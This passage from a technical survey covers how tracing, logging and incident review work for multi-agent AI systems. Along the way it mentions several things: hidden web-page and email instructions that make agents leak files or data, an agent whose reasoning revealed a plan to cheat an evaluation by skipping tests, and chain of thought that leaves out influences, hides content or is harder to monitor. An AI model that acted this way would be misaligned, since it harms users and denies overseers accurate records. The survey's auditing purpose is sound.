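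Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, used a reconstructed graph to find the cause of a failure. The program links consecutive actions by the same agent, the sending of each message to its receipt, and actions that produce data to actions that use it. It then traces backwards from the visible error and ranks the actions it reaches. On 550 synthetic failures, each with one planted bug, it ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 given the full trace. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes another graph-based method.

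The graph itself probably contributed little to the program's score. A version that used only an action's position in the run scored 87.3%, while one that used only the graph's structure scored 34.5%. Position may have worked so well because Wang planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. Wang argues that early mistakes do disproportionate damage in real systems too, and the program still found 92.7% of the bugs planted at step 7 or later. But all the traces came from templates, so its performance on real failures is unknown. The graph's edges also mostly record order. About 88% connect consecutive actions or the two ends of a message, following Lamport's first two rules, and only 12% record that one action used another's data.

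### Checking the agent's account against the machine

Spans and provenance graphs usually rely on reports from the agent's own software. A span for a shell command shows that the scaffold requested it, but the command may start other programs and change files that no span records. Cross-layer recording also collects data from the operating system and tries to match it to the software's reports.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this on Linux with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It captures the text that passes between the agent and its model, along with the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. To match the text to the actions, it follows each process back to the agent that started it, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply, and searches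 the reply for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server, and AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37 that covered the whole attack. In another, an agent kept repeating a failed web search. In the third, a team of six coding agents sometimes delayed one another by competing for file locks. Application-level spans might have shown only that some steps were slow.

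These cases show that the approach can work, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often it matches an action to the wrong agent. They write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which seems too strong because two agents that receive replies within the same half second could both appear to have started the same command.

Matching a command to the wrong process can lead to agent A being blamed for something agent B did. Wong and Chen designed ExecWeave to guard against this. It keeps the agent's reports separate from the machine's observations, and it links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. It labels even these links "inferred" and "non-causal".

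This caution doesn't prevent every mistake. ExecWeave's portable collector, which works on several operating systems, takes snapshots at intervals and can miss short-lived processes. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it detected processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it didn't detect them in any trial. If the collector misses the real process and detects one similar process, ExecWeave can link the command to the wrong one, as Wong and Chen confirmed in a controlled test. The portable collector also can't identify which process changed a file, so it wouldn't settle the dispute between the coding agent and the testing agent. A more detailed Linux version can attribute many file operations to processes.

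Wong and Chen tried one real multi-agent run, using the AutoGen framework and a small local model. ExecWeave recorded both sides and joined them in a 60-node graph. But all three agents' records pointed to the same operating-system process, because AutoGen ran the agents inside one program. In such a system, the process ID alone can't show which agent acted.

The two tools' measured costs differ greatly:

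| Tool | Task | Time without | Time with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Understanding a code repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% |
| AgentSight | Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% |
| AgentSight | Compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% |
| ExecWeave | Short file-handling test | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| ExecWeave | Medium file-handling test | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
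| ExecWeave | Long file-handling test | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests differ. ExecWeave's tests consist of reading and writing files and starting processes, which are the operations it has to monitor. AgentSight's tests used a real coding agent, which presumably spent much of its time waiting for the model, so the same recording work would add a smaller percentage. Zheng and colleagues also ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without. Both tools record activity only on the local machine, so they cannot show what happens inside a hosted model or a remote tool server.

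### In the prompt, but did the model use it?

If an operator had recorded everything described so far, the record would show that the stale revenue figure was in the prompt at step 18, which agent wrote it, and when, but not whether the model relied on that copy. The model might have taken the same figure from another message or from its training data.

The model's own explanation can't settle this. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging tool that saves the reasoning text a model writes alongside its tool calls. The tool is unrelated to Wang's program of the same name. The saved text may give an investigator a good lead, but in the survey's terms it is only a declaration. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory record it never mentions. Someone has to run the step again without the stale figure to find out whether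 it made a difference.

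## What records do root-cause analysis and incident review need?

To rerun step 18 without the stale revenue figure, a developer needs the exact prompt the model received, the same model version and settings, and tools that behave as they did the first time. With those, the developer can usually reproduce a bug, change one thing and see whether the bug goes away.

An incident reviewer starts work after a failure has caused harm, and needs more information than a developer looking for the root cause. Suppose the coordinator in the revenue example emailed the "no growth" report to the company's investors. The developer still wants to know where the year went missing. The reviewer also wants to know who received the email, whether anyone approved it, which versions of the models and prompts were running that day, and whether anyone has altered the logs since. Reviewers often work for someone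 other than the operator, such as a regulator or a customer, so they can't simply trust the operator's logs.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would reveal them. They borrow their approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's slip. They group the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

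- **System factors** are problems in the agent that exist before it receives a task. They can lie in the training data, the human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, a tool that fails or has too much access, or a web page with false information.
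- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent handles the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" only to sort observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

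The revenue example has possible causes of all three kinds. The coordinator's request for "the latest revenue" gave the researcher a vague task, which is a contextual factor. If the coordinator's system prompt never told it to pass on dates, that omission is an underlying system factor. The researcher's wrong label looks like an error of understanding. The checker either failed to carry out its instructions or had no tool for looking up the year, in which case the fault is in the system's design. Each of these causes would need a different fix, often made by a different person.

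To choose between such explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation (and sometimes access to the system itself), and information about the system's tools. The table below condenses Ezell and colleagues' list and adds a last row on approvals.

| Record | Question it answers | What is lost without it in the revenue example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and scaffold logs | Did the developer's instructions or code cause the error? | Whether anyone told the coordinator to pass on the year |
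| Full input to each model call | What information did the agent have? | Whether the checker's prompt contained the source document |
| Model's outputs and written reasoning | What did the agent do, and how did it interpret its task? | Whether the researcher noticed that the request was ambiguous |
| Tool arguments, results and errors | Did the error come from outside the model? | Whether the database had already labelled the 2024 figure as 2025 |
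| Tool version and documentation | Did the agent use the tool as its makers intended? | What `find_revenue` returns when the period is "latest" |
| Model and scaffold versions, with change logs | Did a recent change introduce the fault? | Whether the checker stopped looking up years after an update |
| Random seed, temperature and other settings | Can someone repeat the run under the same conditions? | Whether a different result in a re-run comes from the fix or from the settings |
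| State of outside systems before and after | What did the agent change? | Which investors received the wrong figure |
| Permissions and approvals | Who allowed the action? | Whether anyone approved the email |

Many of these records help identify only one kind of cause. A system prompt is evidence about system factors, and a web page the agent read is evidence about context. A reviewer who has both but lacks the model's outputs and reasoning can describe the circumstances of a mistake but can't say what the mistake was.

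In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could name plausible causes of each kind, but they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as untrusted or had done so and followed them anyway. They write that a proper diagnosis would require the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. Because such material is often private, they suggest that an incident report include a redacted log and the exact versions involved, and that the developer keep the full record for investigators who request it.

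### Who approved the action?

A log entry that reads "user confirmed" may not show whether anyone authorised an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a teaching example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve that permission before the email goes out. The agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs what left the firm.

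For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered an event under a user's account. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy, which is enough to disprove the firm's statement. For a later email, the server's log is missing because the firm lost it while moving data. Zhao and colleagues call that case undecidable, since the missing record is not evidence that nobody approved the email.

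Proving the firm's statement true is much harder, because it would require a matching permission for every email and evidence that the logs captured every email. Even then, the records wouldn't show whether the person who approved an email understood what was in it.

### How much does a missing input matter?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing parts of the record affect failure attribution. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs, out of 380 recorded, from three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91. Both worked on research questions and web tasks. SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs, produced the other 44. Chen and colleagues treat its planning and tool-use modules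 as separate components so that they can apply the same method to it.

Every request to a model passed through a small program that saved it with the reply, so the benchmark contains the messages as the systems sent them. The record of each step contains an ID, the agent's name and ID, the complete input, the output and, if the agent used a tool, the tool's name, arguments, results and status. The metadata for each run consists of the task, the system's name, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. Chen and colleagues also kept a runnable copy of each system, and re-running suspect steps raised step accuracy slightly further.

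Three people with experience debugging such systems labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable, and the decisive step is the one where that agent misses it. In the revenue example, the decisive step is the checker's approval.

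Chen and colleagues then asked an AI agent, running on GPT-4o, to find the responsible agent and step. It could browse the trace and open any step, and it knew the right answer to the original task. They repeated the test with parts of the record removed:

| What the method could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
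| No inputs or metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 |

A simpler method, which gave the model the whole trace in one prompt, followed the same pattern. Removing both inputs and metadata reduced performance only slightly more than removing inputs alone. The two probably overlap, since metadata includes the agents' standing prompts, which the inputs usually repeat.

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by 22% over the poorest record. Measured from the full record instead, step accuracy fell by 43% and agent accuracy by 18%. The losses in percentage points are almost the same, 13 for step accuracy and 12 for agent accuracy, but the relative changes differ because step accuracy was much lower to begin with.

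Without inputs, the faulty step is harder to identify than the faulty agent, because an agent's role often suggests whether it was responsible. If the failure involves a bad web search, the browsing agent is a reasonable guess even for someone who has seen only the outputs. But that agent may have acted ten times, and the outputs show only the order of those actions. To find the faulty step, an investigator has to know the agent's input at each one. When the analyst in the revenue example writes "Growth: 0%", it has made an arithmetic error if its prompt contained 4.4 and 4.0 billion, but has calculated correctly if the prompt contained 4.0 billion twice. There are also more steps than agents to consider. Captain-Agent runs in the benchmark averaged 20.5 model calls, and Magentic-One runs averaged 29.3.

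GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current models would presumably do better in every row of the table, and might also be better at guessing what a missing input contained. But some failures will remain ambiguous. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. OpenTelemetry does not save inputs or outputs by default, so a default trace contains less than the least detailed record in this test.

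### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can be an investigator's most direct lead. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. In the revenue example, the researcher might have written that the request gave no year, so it would use the newest filing it could find. That would point the investigator to the coordinator's request. If the checker wrote that it had compared the figure with the original filing, the investigator would have reason to doubt it, because the trace shows that the checker retrieved nothing.

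The reasoning may also differ from what actually produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen, each with its own test:

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
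| Reasoning as scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove part of the reasoning, and check whether performance drops as expected |
| Hidden content | The model encodes information in its choice or order of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance drops |

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young counted how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, it was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

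These rates depend partly on how researchers score the text. Three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also quite unlike a long agent run, so an investigator can't use the figures to estimate how likely a particular piece of reasoning is to be incomplete. They do show that a factor's absence from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

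Young's results also give operators a reason to save the reasoning separately from the answer. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, an operator who saves only the answers loses most of this evidence.

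Reasoning may be getting less informative in some newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the text. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

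Operators often can't save a model's full reasoning, because the makers of the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models give customers only a summary. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the original: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving access to qualified outsiders instead, such as government bodies and accredited researchers. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a pilot risk assessment. An incident reviewer without such an agreement has to work from the summary, which may omit the part of the reasoning that explains the failure.

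### Protecting the record from later changes

An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to delete or edit its own logs there, by accident or otherwise. The usual protection is append-only storage on a separate system, where the agent's software can add records but has no permission to change or remove them. An operator can make later changes detectable by linking the records in a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates each record's hash from three things: the previous hash, the record's number and its contents. In simplified form, using the standard hash function SHA-256:

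```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, record(n) )
```

Suppose record 3 contains the researcher's reply, and someone changes "4.0 billion" to "4.4 billion" to make the researcher look right. The stored hash for record 3 no longer matches its contents. If the person replaces that hash too, record 4 fails the check, because its hash was computed from record 3's old hash. To hide the change, the person must recalculate every later hash as well. Anyone who controls the entire log can do this, and the result will pass every internal check. To expose such a rewrite, an auditor needs an earlier copy of the latest hash from somewhere the operator can't alter. That copy can expose changes only to records written before the operator deposited it.

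A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the log's contents, and a timestamp from an outside service shows that the contents existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta proposed linked hashes for timestamping documents in 1991, and *NovaFabric* (2026) applies a signature and a trusted timestamp to the record of a complete agent run. The operator can keep the log private because the outside service needs only its hash. But as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, others still have to trust an operator that runs an append-only log within its own systems.

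### A sealed log can still be false

Hashes and signatures protect a record only after it is written, so they can't reveal that it was wrong or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hearsay* (2026) with aider, an open-source coding assistant. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made its scaffold write false records. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

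Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. The SWE-agent scaffold accepts only one tool call per turn. If a model sends more, the scaffold rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing calls, from this or one other cause, in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models they tested. The logs looked orderly and contained nothing false, but an investigator could still blame the model for an odd change of plan that the scaffold had forced on it.

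Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made a single change to each of 115 logs and asked three AI models to judge whether each log had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. A majority vote of three human readers caught 37%. Yet the AI models could name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. A log can therefore be very useful to a developer even when an outside reviewer has little means of checking it.

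A second record, kept by a program outside the scaffold's control, did work. The program logged all traffic between the scaffold and the model, every process that started on the machine, and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records to find items that the scaffold had left out or added. Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules in advance and tried them on runs with a model they had not used before. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

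The outside program needs to monitor both the model traffic and the machine. In one experiment, the scaffold changed a failing test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the model traffic matched the false log. The record of processes still contained the exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. Exit codes are much less useful for checking tools that return text. For example, if a remote database returned the wrong revenue figure with a success code, both records would contain that figure.

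None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. Their experiments covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but independent records are also possible for other kinds of work. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log passes verification but contains only three. Comparing the two records doesn't explain why the counts differ. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, or a person may have used the same account.

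A second record is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. An operator who runs both the scaffold and the outside program could rewrite the two logs to agree. To guard against this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their own record exactly. If the provider keeps no copies or won't release them, an auditor has to trust the operator for that part of the record.

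## How do current agent-tracing tools compare?

Most teams that want these records send their spans to an existing product, and its defaults largely determine what an investigator can read months later. LangSmith, made by the company behind the LangChain agent framework, is built for AI applications. Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, MLflow, Weights & Biases Weave, Braintrust and AgentOps do much the same job. Datadog and Honeycomb started as monitoring products for ordinary software and have added features for agents.

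Some agent software has built-in tracing, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Researchers who evaluate models often work from transcripts rather than production traces. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and saves the transcripts. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, helps people search large collections of transcripts.

Wong and Chen compared the documentation of LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, AgentOps and Weave in September 2026. All five show nested steps, and Phoenix and AgentOps build directly on OpenTelemetry. Phoenix also uses OpenInference, a separate set of attribute names for AI spans. None of the tools has a documented way to observe processes, files or network connections independently of the agent's own software, though developers can add such data in custom spans.

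The table below compares two agent platforms with two general monitoring products, as of late 2026. "Not documented" means the vendor guides named in the following pages don't mention the feature. A dash means the feature wasn't checked.

| | LangSmith | Langfuse | Datadog | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source or self-hosted | Self-hosting available | Both | – | – |
| OpenTelemetry | Import and export | Import; stored traces can go to cloud storage | Export from its tracing libraries | Import |
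| Full prompts by default | Usually | Depends on the tracing library | – | Only if the developer sends them |
| Traces across programs | Yes, if both sides opt in | Yes, through OpenTelemetry | Yes | Yes, through OpenTelemetry |
| Links beyond parent and child | Not documented | Not documented | Yes | – |
| Replay from a step | For agents built with LangGraph | – | – | – |
| Default sampling | Keeps every trace | Keeps every trace | – | – |
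| Default retention | 14 days | No automatic deletion | 15 or 30 days for indexed spans | – |
| Tamper protection for traces | Not documented | Not documented | – | – |
| Automatic diagnosis | Engine | Halo, on request | Bits AI SRE | – |

### Which steps and texts the platforms save

According to LangChain's *Sample traces* and Langfuse's sampling guide, both tools keep every trace by default. That suits an investigator who needs the trace of one particular report. But a platform that keeps every trace can still lose some spans.

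Langfuse's tracing package exports mainly spans related to language models, according to the company's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability*. The default filter leaves out a scaffold step if a developer records it with an ordinary OpenTelemetry library and gives it no AI attributes. The chart-drawing failure at IBM arose in a step of this kind, where a program read the model's output, so the developer would have to loosen the filter to see it.

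Platforms also translate incoming attributes into their own fields, and some details can get lost. Langfuse maps the requested model and the responding model to the same field, so an investigator may have to search the raw metadata to see whether they differed. Its list of accepted names for a model's input includes `gen_ai.prompt` but not `gen_ai.input.messages`, the name in OpenTelemetry's current conventions. Langfuse's software may accept names that aren't on the list, but a developer would be wise to send a test trace and check that the text appears.

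Langfuse also repairs incomplete spans instead of rejecting them. If a span lacks a start or end time, it copies the other one, so the operation appears to have taken no time. If both are missing, it uses the time the span arrived. An investigator reconstructing the order of events should therefore distrust spans with zero duration.

Token counts had a similar problem until late 2026, when Langfuse's *Changelog* announced that the platform would stop estimating missing counts because the estimates hid the gaps. Estimates are also poor evidence of a dropped message, because a count that Langfuse calculates from the saved text would be the same even if the model received different text.

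LangSmith calls its spans "runs". LangChain's *Usage and billing* states that programs typically send a run's inputs and outputs both when they create it and when they update it, so the text of prompts usually reaches LangSmith without extra work. Docker notes, however, that LangSmith and Langfuse accept traces but not OpenTelemetry's separate log records. If the scaffold writes an error message only to a log, the investigator has to look for it elsewhere.

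*Langfuse for Agents* (Blume, 2025) describes a Langfuse view that lists all the tools available to a model at the top of each model call, next to the tools it called. In the revenue example, the list would show whether the checker had a tool for looking up filings. The view depends on the trace including tool descriptions, which OpenTelemetry's conventions make opt-in.

### Getting two programs into one trace

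MLflow's *Distributed Tracing* uses the standard `traceparent` header to join a client's spans to those of a remote agent. LangSmith also supports OpenTelemetry's method, but its own tracing package sends a different header, `langsmith-trace`. A coordinator agent that sends only `langsmith-trace` will probably not share a trace with a researcher agent whose software reads `traceparent`.

Distributed tracing in LangChain's agent server requires both the client and the server to opt in, according to *Agent Server distributed tracing*. LangChain's *Distributed tracing* warns developers to accept LangSmith's tracing headers only from services they trust, because an outside caller could use them to influence how the platform records a run. The headers are therefore meant for linking programs within one organisation.

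Even within one organisation, trace IDs may be incompatible. OpenTelemetry span IDs are 8 bytes long, while LangSmith run IDs are 16 bytes. LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry* explains that an OpenTelemetry span therefore can't be linked to an existing LangSmith run through its ordinary parent field, so the developer has to add special attributes containing the full IDs.

### The missing year in LangSmith and Honeycomb

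If every program in the revenue example sends its spans to LangSmith, the investigator sees all sixteen spans, nested as in the earlier trace. The investigator can usually read the text of each one, including the coordinator's vague request and the result of `find_revenue`.

Now suppose a different team runs the researcher and sends its spans to another product, while the coordinator's program and the tool server still use LangSmith. LangSmith receives the coordinator's eight spans but not the researcher's six. The tool server's two spans also disappear, even though the server sent them, because the first one's parent is the researcher's `tools/call` span, which LangSmith never receives. LangChain explains that the platform holds such a span in case its parent arrives later and eventually discards it. On self-hosted installations, the default wait is 12 hours.

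The tool server gets no error message, because LangSmith reports success before it processes the spans. One of the two lost spans records the search of the company's filings and is the best evidence of where the figure came from. An investigator who doesn't know this rule could easily conclude that the tool server had no tracing.

To prevent the loss, the developer can set the `langsmith.is_root` attribute on the tool server's first span. LangSmith then ignores the missing parent and displays the tool server's work as a separate tree. Setting this attribute everywhere would split traces whose parents do arrive.

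Honeycomb's Agent Timeline uses the same data but groups a conversation's spans by agent name. If all four agents have names, the investigator can quickly see that the checker made one model call and used no tools. If the researcher's service leaves out the name, its work appears under "Unknown". If the service inherits the coordinator's name, the researcher's search for the wrong figure looks like the coordinator's work, and the investigator may blame the wrong agent.

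Honeycomb asks developers to create the `invoke_agent` span in the calling agent and not in the called agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a span in both, and the earlier trace has both for the call to the researcher. A developer who follows Honeycomb's guide would remove the inner span, which the researcher creates.

Honeycomb shows the text of prompts and replies only if the developer sends it. Without that text, an investigator can't see that the year is missing. Developers can also keep large texts in outside storage and put a reference in the span, but the investigator then needs the stored copy to last as long as the trace.

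According to Honeycomb, Claude Code's telemetry includes the conversation ID, the requested model, and the names and IDs of tool calls, but not agent names, token counts or OpenTelemetry's standard span names. Honeycomb provides a configuration that adds these. If an operator runs several copies of Claude Code under the same name, the timeline will merge them into a single agent. Traces from Anthropic's hosted agents and its API already follow OpenTelemetry's conventions.

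### Traces that expire before anyone looks

In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, people took up to 60 days to notice a silent failure. LangSmith's basic retention period is 14 days, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*, and deleted traces cannot be recovered. A team that noticed the wrong revenue figure three weeks later would no longer have the trace.

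LangSmith keeps some traces longer, for a higher price. The longer period used to be 400 days, but for new traces on LangChain's cloud service the maximum fell to 180 days on 14 September 2026. By default, a trace gets the longer period when a new automatic evaluator scores it or a new automation rule selects it. LangChain notes that a trace does not get the longer period when someone comments on it in the web interface or adds it by hand to a queue for human review, so a trace that a reviewer has marked as important can still be deleted two weeks after the run. Organisations that run LangSmith on their own machines can choose whether to turn on automatic deletion, as LangChain's *Enable TTL and data retention* describes.

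Langfuse's *Data Retention* describes the opposite default, in which the platform keeps all traces until a customer sets a retention period. On Langfuse's cloud service, though, the customer's plan limits how far back they can look, from 30 days on the free plan to three years on the more expensive ones, even though the older data still exists. Customers can also save a trace's input and output to a dataset, and this copy remains after the trace expires. But the dataset's link to the trace then stops working, so an investigator would have the wrong answer without the steps that produced it.

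Datadog's general tracing product keeps indexed spans for 15 or 30 days, depending on the plan, according to Datadog's *Data Retention Periods*. Once someone views a trace, Datadog keeps it for the life of the account.

### Spans that never arrive

A platform can also reject spans when there are too many. LangSmith rejects any runs beyond the first 25,000 in a trace. It also limits how many events and how much data a customer can send each hour. A run that starts at 2 MB and grows to 3 MB counts as 5 MB, because the program sends its contents twice. LangSmith's package retries after a rejection, but it will run out of retries if the program stays over the limit for long enough. Developers would particularly want to see the trace of an agent stuck in a loop, but such an agent is especially likely to reach these limits.

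The LangChain and Langfuse guides explain how spans go missing, but they don't report how often this happens or how much time tracing adds to a run, and they include no independent tests of either. The overheads given earlier for AgentSight and ExecWeave are for operating-system recorders, so they can't be used to estimate the overhead of these products.

A team can measure lost spans and added delay itself. To measure loss, it can have each program count the spans it creates and compare the total with the number the platform stored. To measure delay, it can run the same tasks with tracing on and off. The delay test works best with prerecorded model replies, because the response times of live models vary so much that they could hide a small overhead.

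### Running part of a task again

LangChain's LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a series of connected steps, saves the state of a run at checkpoints. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes how a developer can replay the run from a checkpoint unchanged, or "fork" it by editing the saved state first. Either way, LangGraph doesn't repeat the steps before the checkpoint. In the revenue example, a developer could change the request to "revenue for 2025" and see whether the report comes out right. The original run stays in the history.

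The steps after the checkpoint run again, making new model calls and new requests to outside services. The models may answer differently, and an agent that emailed reports would send them again unless the developer disabled the email tool. The checkpoints may also be too coarse. If the researcher is a self-contained group of steps inside the larger system, LangGraph by default treats the whole group as one step. The developer can then restart the researcher from the beginning, but not between its search and its reply, where it might have attached the wrong year to a correct figure.

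LangGraph can resume an agent partway through a task because it runs the agent as well as recording it. A trace from another framework shows what each step received and produced, but it doesn't include a program that can continue from that step.

### Letting the product find the fault

LangSmith Engine, which LangChain launched in May 2026, is an agent that looks for recurring problems in production traces. LangChain's *Engine overview* lists the kinds of trace Engine selects, including those with errors, unusual behaviour or user feedback, and those that look normal but contain a wrong answer. Engine groups similar failures, names a root cause and proposes a change to the prompt or code. It can also read the customer's source code, which would help with the missing year if the coordinator's prompt is stored there.

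Engine may never examine a particular failure. Customers choose what share of their traces it analyses, and it stops when it reaches a spending limit, by default $750 a month for the whole organisation on LangChain's cloud service. It also focuses on recurring problems, so it might miss a single wrong revenue report, although a user can flag the trace.

Engine also lowers the severity of any category of issue that developers repeatedly dismiss, one level at a time and never below "low". A team that considers vague requests acceptable could therefore lead Engine to rate the coordinator's omission as minor. This rule may suit the team's daily work, but an outside reviewer would want to know about it.

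The evidence that Engine works well comes from its maker, LangChain. *New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, 2026) reports that Engine scores more than twice as well as it did at launch on IssueBench, the company's internal test of finding and grouping problems. It also reports that Engine's fixes score 25% better on public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, and that Engine has found more than 20,000 issues in over 60 million traces.

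None of these figures measures the share of diagnoses that were correct. A doubled score could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and a count of issues found includes any false ones. In August 2026, Saltzgaber and Tannyhill listed automatically testing the proposed fixes as a future feature. Until Engine has it, the "root cause" is a suggestion that developers still need to test.

Langfuse's assistant, Halo, depends more on the investigator. Langfuse released it as a public beta in June 2026. It answers questions about traces in plain language, and since September it can also run code over thousands of spans. An investigator could ask it for every run in which the coordinator requested revenue without specifying a year. The results would show whether the coordinator had made this vague request repeatedly or only once, but they wouldn't establish what caused the wrong report.

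Datadog's Bits AI SRE investigates incidents automatically. Datadog keeps these investigations for the life of the account, much longer than it keeps most spans, so a reviewer may find a conclusion after some of the evidence for it has expired.

### Traccia's attempt to add an audit trail

Agent-tracing products so far mainly serve developers, not outside reviewers. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Algen.AI that adds approval records and tamper detection to OpenTelemetry traces.

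In Traccia's example, an assistant recommends whether to approve a loan. The developer first registers it as high-risk. When a request arrives, one check blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another removes personal information such as email addresses. Traccia then records the model call and adds hashes of the input and output. A person later reviews the trace, and the system saves the reviewer's identity, decision and comments with the trace ID. Traccia can combine all this with any incident reports in one file, labelled with the relevant articles of the EU's AI Act, such as the one that requires high-risk systems to keep logs.

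This would fill some of the gaps in the revenue example. The file would include any incident report the team opened and the name of anyone who reviewed the run. But in the loan example the review comes after the run. Such a review shows that someone looked at the decision, and it can show permission only if the company holds the action until the reviewer has finished. If the email to investors went out immediately, a later approval wouldn't mean that anyone had authorised it.

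Traccia's protection against tampering is weaker than Naik and colleagues claim. They call the result "tamperproof" and write that the hashes make any modification evident, but they describe no signature, outside timestamp or independently held copy. Someone who controls the file could therefore rewrite both it and its hash.

Traccia also limits span nesting to ten levels by default, so that a runaway program doesn't fill the machine's memory. The revenue trace is already eight levels deep at the search of the company's filings. If the limit applies across services, a researcher that delegated the search to another agent could exceed it, and the deepest spans are often closest to the source of the data.

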